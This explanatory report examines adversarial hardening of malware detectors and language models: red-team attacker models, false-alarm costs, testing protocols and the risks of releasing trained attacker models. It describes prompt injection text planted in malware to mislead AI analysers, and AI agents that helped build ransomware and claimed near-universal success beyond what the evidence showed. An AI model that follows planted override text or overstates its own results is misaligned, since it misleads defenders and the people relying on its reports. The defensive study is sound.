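The evidence supports part of this reply. Variety in training improved resistance to new attackers in McFadden and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of GPT-Red's attacks in every test that held out GPT-Red's strongest attacks, whole datasets or a whole kind of task from training, which is hard to explain if GPT-5.6 had only memorised its training examples.

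However, those attacks came from the same attacker as the training data. GPT-5.6 also resisted people's saved attacks, but those people had no chance to adapt them. In some tests, GPT-Red could revise its drafts against GPT-5.6, but it had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. A test comparable to the one in Go would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 until the attacker stopped improving. After KataGo had trained on practice positions, the original ring attacker never beat it, but further training raised the attacker's win rate to 92%.

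Zhang and colleagues' agent comes closest to passing such a test, since an attacker that kept learning had a success rate of at most 0.59% against it. But that attacker came from the same game as the agent.

McFadden and colleagues' more varied training helped greatly when attackers kept to the moves used in training, but hardly at all when attackers had the full set of moves. Using more computing power to run a larger game won't fix that unless the designers also add moves.

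Widening the range of attacks in the game is easier for language models than for malware detectors. An attacker that writes text can produce almost any wording, so the designers mainly have to vary where the text appears, what the attacker wants and which tasks the defender is doing. In a malware game, someone has to program each new kind of change and check that the malware still works before the attacker can use it.

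## What does hardening cost, and how should a hardened detector be tested?

Hardening can take computing time, reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat, and cause extra false alarms. The false alarms can be the most expensive part for a company, because people have to check them.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a company scans a million files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Hardening raises the detector's catch rate from 90% to 95% but also raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%.

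| | Before hardening | After hardening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 900 | 950 | +50 |
| False alarms | 999 | 4,995 | +3,996 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 16% | −31 points |

The company gets about 80 extra false alarms for each extra malicious file it catches. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check an alarm, the extra work takes 666 hours a day, which would occupy more than 80 people. The change is worthwhile only if missing a malicious file costs at least 80 times as much as checking a false alarm. That may be true of ransomware in a hospital, but probably not of adware.

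Even specialists can underestimate how many false alarms a detector will produce. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more than its developers expected. They still preferred extra alarms to missed attacks, as long as analysts were available to review them. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimates that false-positive rates fell only about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data grew by much more.

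The tolerable false-positive rate depends on how much the detector has to scan. *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (2015) found that each computer in customer networks ran about five previously unseen programs a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore meant five false alarms a day for every 1,000 computers, which a small team could handle.

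The same rate would be useless for a detector that reads every event on a network. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes two weeks of customer data containing 11.8 trillion events. A rate of 0.1% would produce almost 12 billion false alarms from that data. The company passes events through several layers of simple rules, learned models and filters, which left 81,573 serious alerts, fewer than 50 per customer on average.

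### What hardening has cost in practice

In the Android tests by McFadden and colleagues, hardening lowered the detectors' average F1 on unaltered apps from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month. The effect varied widely between detectors. A random forest lost 1.5 points and one neural network gained slightly, while SecSVM, a linear detector designed to resist evasion, fell from 78.7 to 60.8. F1 combines false alarms and missed malware, so these figures don't show how much of the loss came from false alarms.

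*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) reports missed malware and false alarms separately. One hardened Android detector missed only 0.86% of malware but wrongly flagged 7.86% of harmless apps, which the paper attributes to adversarial training. At that rate, the company in the example would get about 78,500 false alarms a day. Even this result makes the detector look better than it is, because it was allowed to set aside apps that were difficult to classify.

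Google faced a similar choice with Magika, a neural network that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. An attacker who fools Magika can get a file sent to the wrong scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) hardened a copy of the network against attacks that changed up to 10 bytes, and its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%. When they trained it against changes of up to 15 bytes, accuracy fell below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the network was trained against still succeeded nearly every time, so the researchers chose a different defence.

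Hardening does not always cause these losses. Lucas and colleagues' best hardened detector caught as much ordinary malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate as their unhardened one.

The computing bill can also be large. Li and colleagues' cheapest way of hardening against edited programs made each monthly update 3.2 times as slow, and Li and colleagues spent about two-thirds of that time generating attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) compares adversarial training with a cheaper defence:

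| | Adversarial training | Cheaper defence |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate | 28.6% | 34.4% |
| Malware caught without an attack | 91.8% | 93.0% |
| Computing cost, relative to no defence | about 10 times | 1.76 times |

The paper puts the saving at $401,000 a year and argues that this outweighs the extra evasions. Whether it does depends on how many attacks the company faces and how much damage each successful one causes.

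### What real attackers do

The benefit of hardening also depends on how many attackers use the disguises it counters. Suppose hardening raises the catch rate for files disguised in these ways from 20% to 90% and leaves the rate for other malware unchanged. If 1% of the 1,000 malicious files in the example are disguised in these ways, the company catches 7 more files a day, with 571 extra false alarms for each. If half of them are, it catches 350 more a day, with about 11 extra false alarms for each.

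In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that attackers outside research use gradients to choose their changes. They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Hyrum Anderson had also led the early ransomware game.

They also carried out the phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues recount, in which attackers relied on simple image edits of a kind known for decades. In July 2022, the detector marked about 9,000 pages as uncertain, and most were simply unlike anything in its training data.

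Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which people tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few submissions as possible. The winning team used 320 submissions and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an attack algorithm. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last. Counting submissions therefore leaves out the time attackers spend on an attack.

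*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found that researchers without malicious motives carried out many of the publicly documented "real-world" attacks on machine learning. It argues that cheaper measures than a robust model could have reduced the risk. For intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't normally see a detector's gradients, or submit inputs and see how it classifies them.

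Simple methods can beat commercial products. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95% of antivirus* (2026) reports that a researcher's malformed archive file got past 60 of 63 antivirus products. An obvious countermeasure would also flag a lot of ordinary software.

Criminals also copy tricks from one another. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) studied 84 malware samples containing text meant to mislead AI models that analyse them. One early message appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. The best techniques worked in about 35% of test runs, but the text has to be readable, so defenders can search for it.

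None of this proves that sophisticated attacks are rare, because a completely successful evasion may leave no record. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

Attackers have also begun to automate writing and testing malware. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against commercial products on virtual machines. The agents developed nearly 80 software modules and tried more than 70 techniques, and the attacker later deployed ransomware. The agents worked much like the attacker in a training game, but they used a commercial coding assistant and didn't need gradients. Sophos says they cut weeks of work to days. In their notes, the agents claimed near-universal success, but the evidence didn't fully support this.

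Developing malware faster doesn't guarantee more successful attacks. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* that only 12 of 405 AI-linked malware samples studied by the security company Palo Alto Networks had reached computers in real use.

### When raising the attacker's cost is enough

Most attackers want to make money and will choose the cheapest route, so a defence that they can still beat may nevertheless make an attack unprofitable. Suppose an attacker spends $F$ preparing a method and $c$ on each of $N$ attempts, and a share $p$ of the attempts succeed. The average cost of a success is

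$$\frac{F/N+c}{p}$$

If an attacker spends $10,000 on preparation and $1 on each of 100 attempts, and 20% succeed, each success costs $505. If hardening lowers the success rate to 2%, each success costs $5,050, and a theft worth $1,000 is no longer profitable.

An attacker who makes 100,000 attempts pays $5.50 per success before hardening and $55 afterwards, so the same theft remains very profitable. Frequent retraining can help against large campaigns if it forces attackers to prepare a new method after fewer attempts.

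Making one route harder for attackers also achieves little if an easier route remains open. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence, which has several layers that combine learned models with other techniques. The first layers are designed to stop large-scale attacks, and a spammer has to get past every layer. A company with such layers can accept an imperfect detector more easily than one that relies on a single detector. It may still need a stronger defence against spies, who will spend a lot to get into one particular network.

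Nasr and colleagues took this approach with Gmail. They aimed to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system, not to make it impossible to fool. Before the defence, an attacker could fool Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file without breaking it. The defence uses a secret key to scramble the bytes before the network reads them. An attacker who trained 512 practice models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses it in Gmail.

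An attacker who obtained the key and the network could still fool the defence, and so could one able to submit many test files. Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort, because a malware author has no reason to keep that number small.

### How to test a hardened detector

A hardened detector's evasion rate means little without the conditions of the test. A good test includes these steps:

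1. **Train a new attacker after freezing the detector.** In Go, a defender that almost always beat its earlier opponents could still lose most of its games to a fresh attacker. The new attacker should also have full access to the detector. As McFadden and colleagues explain, a black-box test confuses a detector's robustness with the difficulty of attacking it without information.
2. **Use a different attack algorithm.** The detector may have learned the habits of one attacker. Both attackers should have the same moves, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a better result came from a better strategy or from extra options.
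3. **Withhold some moves from training.** McFadden and colleagues withheld half of the moves, then gave them back to the attacker in steps of 10% of the full set. This shows how quickly protection fades as attackers find new moves, as well as how bad it gets.
4. **Use data from after the training period.** Software changes, and an evasion rate usually leaves out malware that the detector misses without any disguise. If a detector catches 60% of new malware and attackers can disguise a tenth of that successfully, 46% gets through in total, although the evasion rate is only 10%.
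5. **State the attacker's budget.** If each submission has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker limited to one has a 1% success rate, while an attacker allowed 20 has an 18% success rate. The report should also give the computing power used and the hours people spent on the attack.
6. **Measure false alarms on realistic harmless inputs.** These should include inputs that resemble attacks, such as harmless programs run through the same editing software. Sophos tests its prompt injection detector with this problem in mind, because security reports are full of language about attacks and a detector that flagged them all would be unusable.

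Researchers can make an attack look better by giving it more resources. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that studies of gradient-based attacks often used different settings and numbers of model queries, which made comparisons unfair. Too small an attack budget can also make a defence look strong, so developers should report the evasion rate at several budgets.

The test set has to be large enough to support the claim. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless files with no false alarms, and more if any occur. Engineers should also compare the hardened and unhardened detectors at the same false-positive rate. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of a stricter threshold for better learning.

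The rule for labeling malware can also change the result. McFadden and colleagues normally counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus products flagged it. When they required four, their black-box attacker's average evasion rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. The stricter rule made the practice detectors better stand-ins for the targets and changed which malware was included in the test.

### Releasing a retrained detector

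Engineers need to test a detector every time they retrain it, because an update that fixes one weakness can create another. They can use a gate, which is a set of limits that a new model must meet before it replaces the old one.

SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* describes a conference talk on such a system for a guard classifier. AI agents continually write new attacks and try them on the live model. Attacks that get through are verified and added to the training data, along with legitimate prompts that the model wrongly blocked. The retrained model replaces the old one only if it still catches enough attacks and its false positives stay within a set limit.

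In the company example, a gate might require a catch rate of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. The hardened detector would fail because it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless files. Engineers could raise the alarm threshold until the detector met the false-positive limit, then check whether it still caught at least 90% of the malware.

The gate should also limit how often old and new attackers can evade the detector. Retraining on ordinary new files weakened McFadden and colleagues' hardened detectors, and a gate that checked only false alarms and detection of ordinary malware could have let those updates through.

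Engineers have to keep the gate's test data out of training and replace it from time to time. If each bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Someone also has to check the failures that the attacking agents report, since a large batch can contain many false ones. Hardening can therefore move some of the work from checking alarms to checking training data.

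### When the trained attacker is itself a weapon

A program that trains a detector by evading it could also help criminals. A learned policy can work on detectors it never trained against, so someone who stole such a program might not have to retrain it. Developers have tried three ways of managing this risk.

The first is secrecy. Wallace and colleagues keep GPT-Red inside OpenAI to limit direct misuse of the abilities it was trained to have. But this also prevents other companies from hardening their own models with it and makes OpenAI's results harder for outsiders to check.

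Microsoft made CyberBattleSim too abstract for agents trained in it to attack real systems directly, and presented this as a safeguard against misuse. But the abstraction also makes the simulated attacks less realistic, and a detector needs realistic attacks to learn from.

Outflank, a security-testing company, chose to release its model openly. Avery announced the language model in *Training Specialist Models*; it was trained with reinforcement learning to write malware that evades detection. Avery argued that large AI companies concentrate on general abilities and restrict this kind of security testing, leaving a gap that small teams can fill. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) reports that after three months of training, the model got past Microsoft's antivirus product about 8% of the time. Anyone who downloads such a model can use it to test a product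 or to attack one.

Criminals do read what researchers publish. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), files from the ransomware attacker's lab suggest that some of its ideas came from security companies' blogs. But that attacker built the lab with commercial tools, so withholding trained attacker models would not have stopped the project. Publication also helps defenders find mistakes. Apruzzese and colleagues argue for releasing source code so that later researchers can correct it, and found that only half of the research papers they examined had released theirs.

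A trained attacker that already works against a widely used product poses a more immediate risk than a description of how to train one. Its developers can reduce that risk by waiting to publish until the product's maker has had time to fix the weakness, as Nasr and colleagues did with Google. Magika's public release made their attack easier, because Gmail used the same network, but it also let them study the weakness. Google kept the public version available and put the scrambled one, with its secret key, into Gmail.
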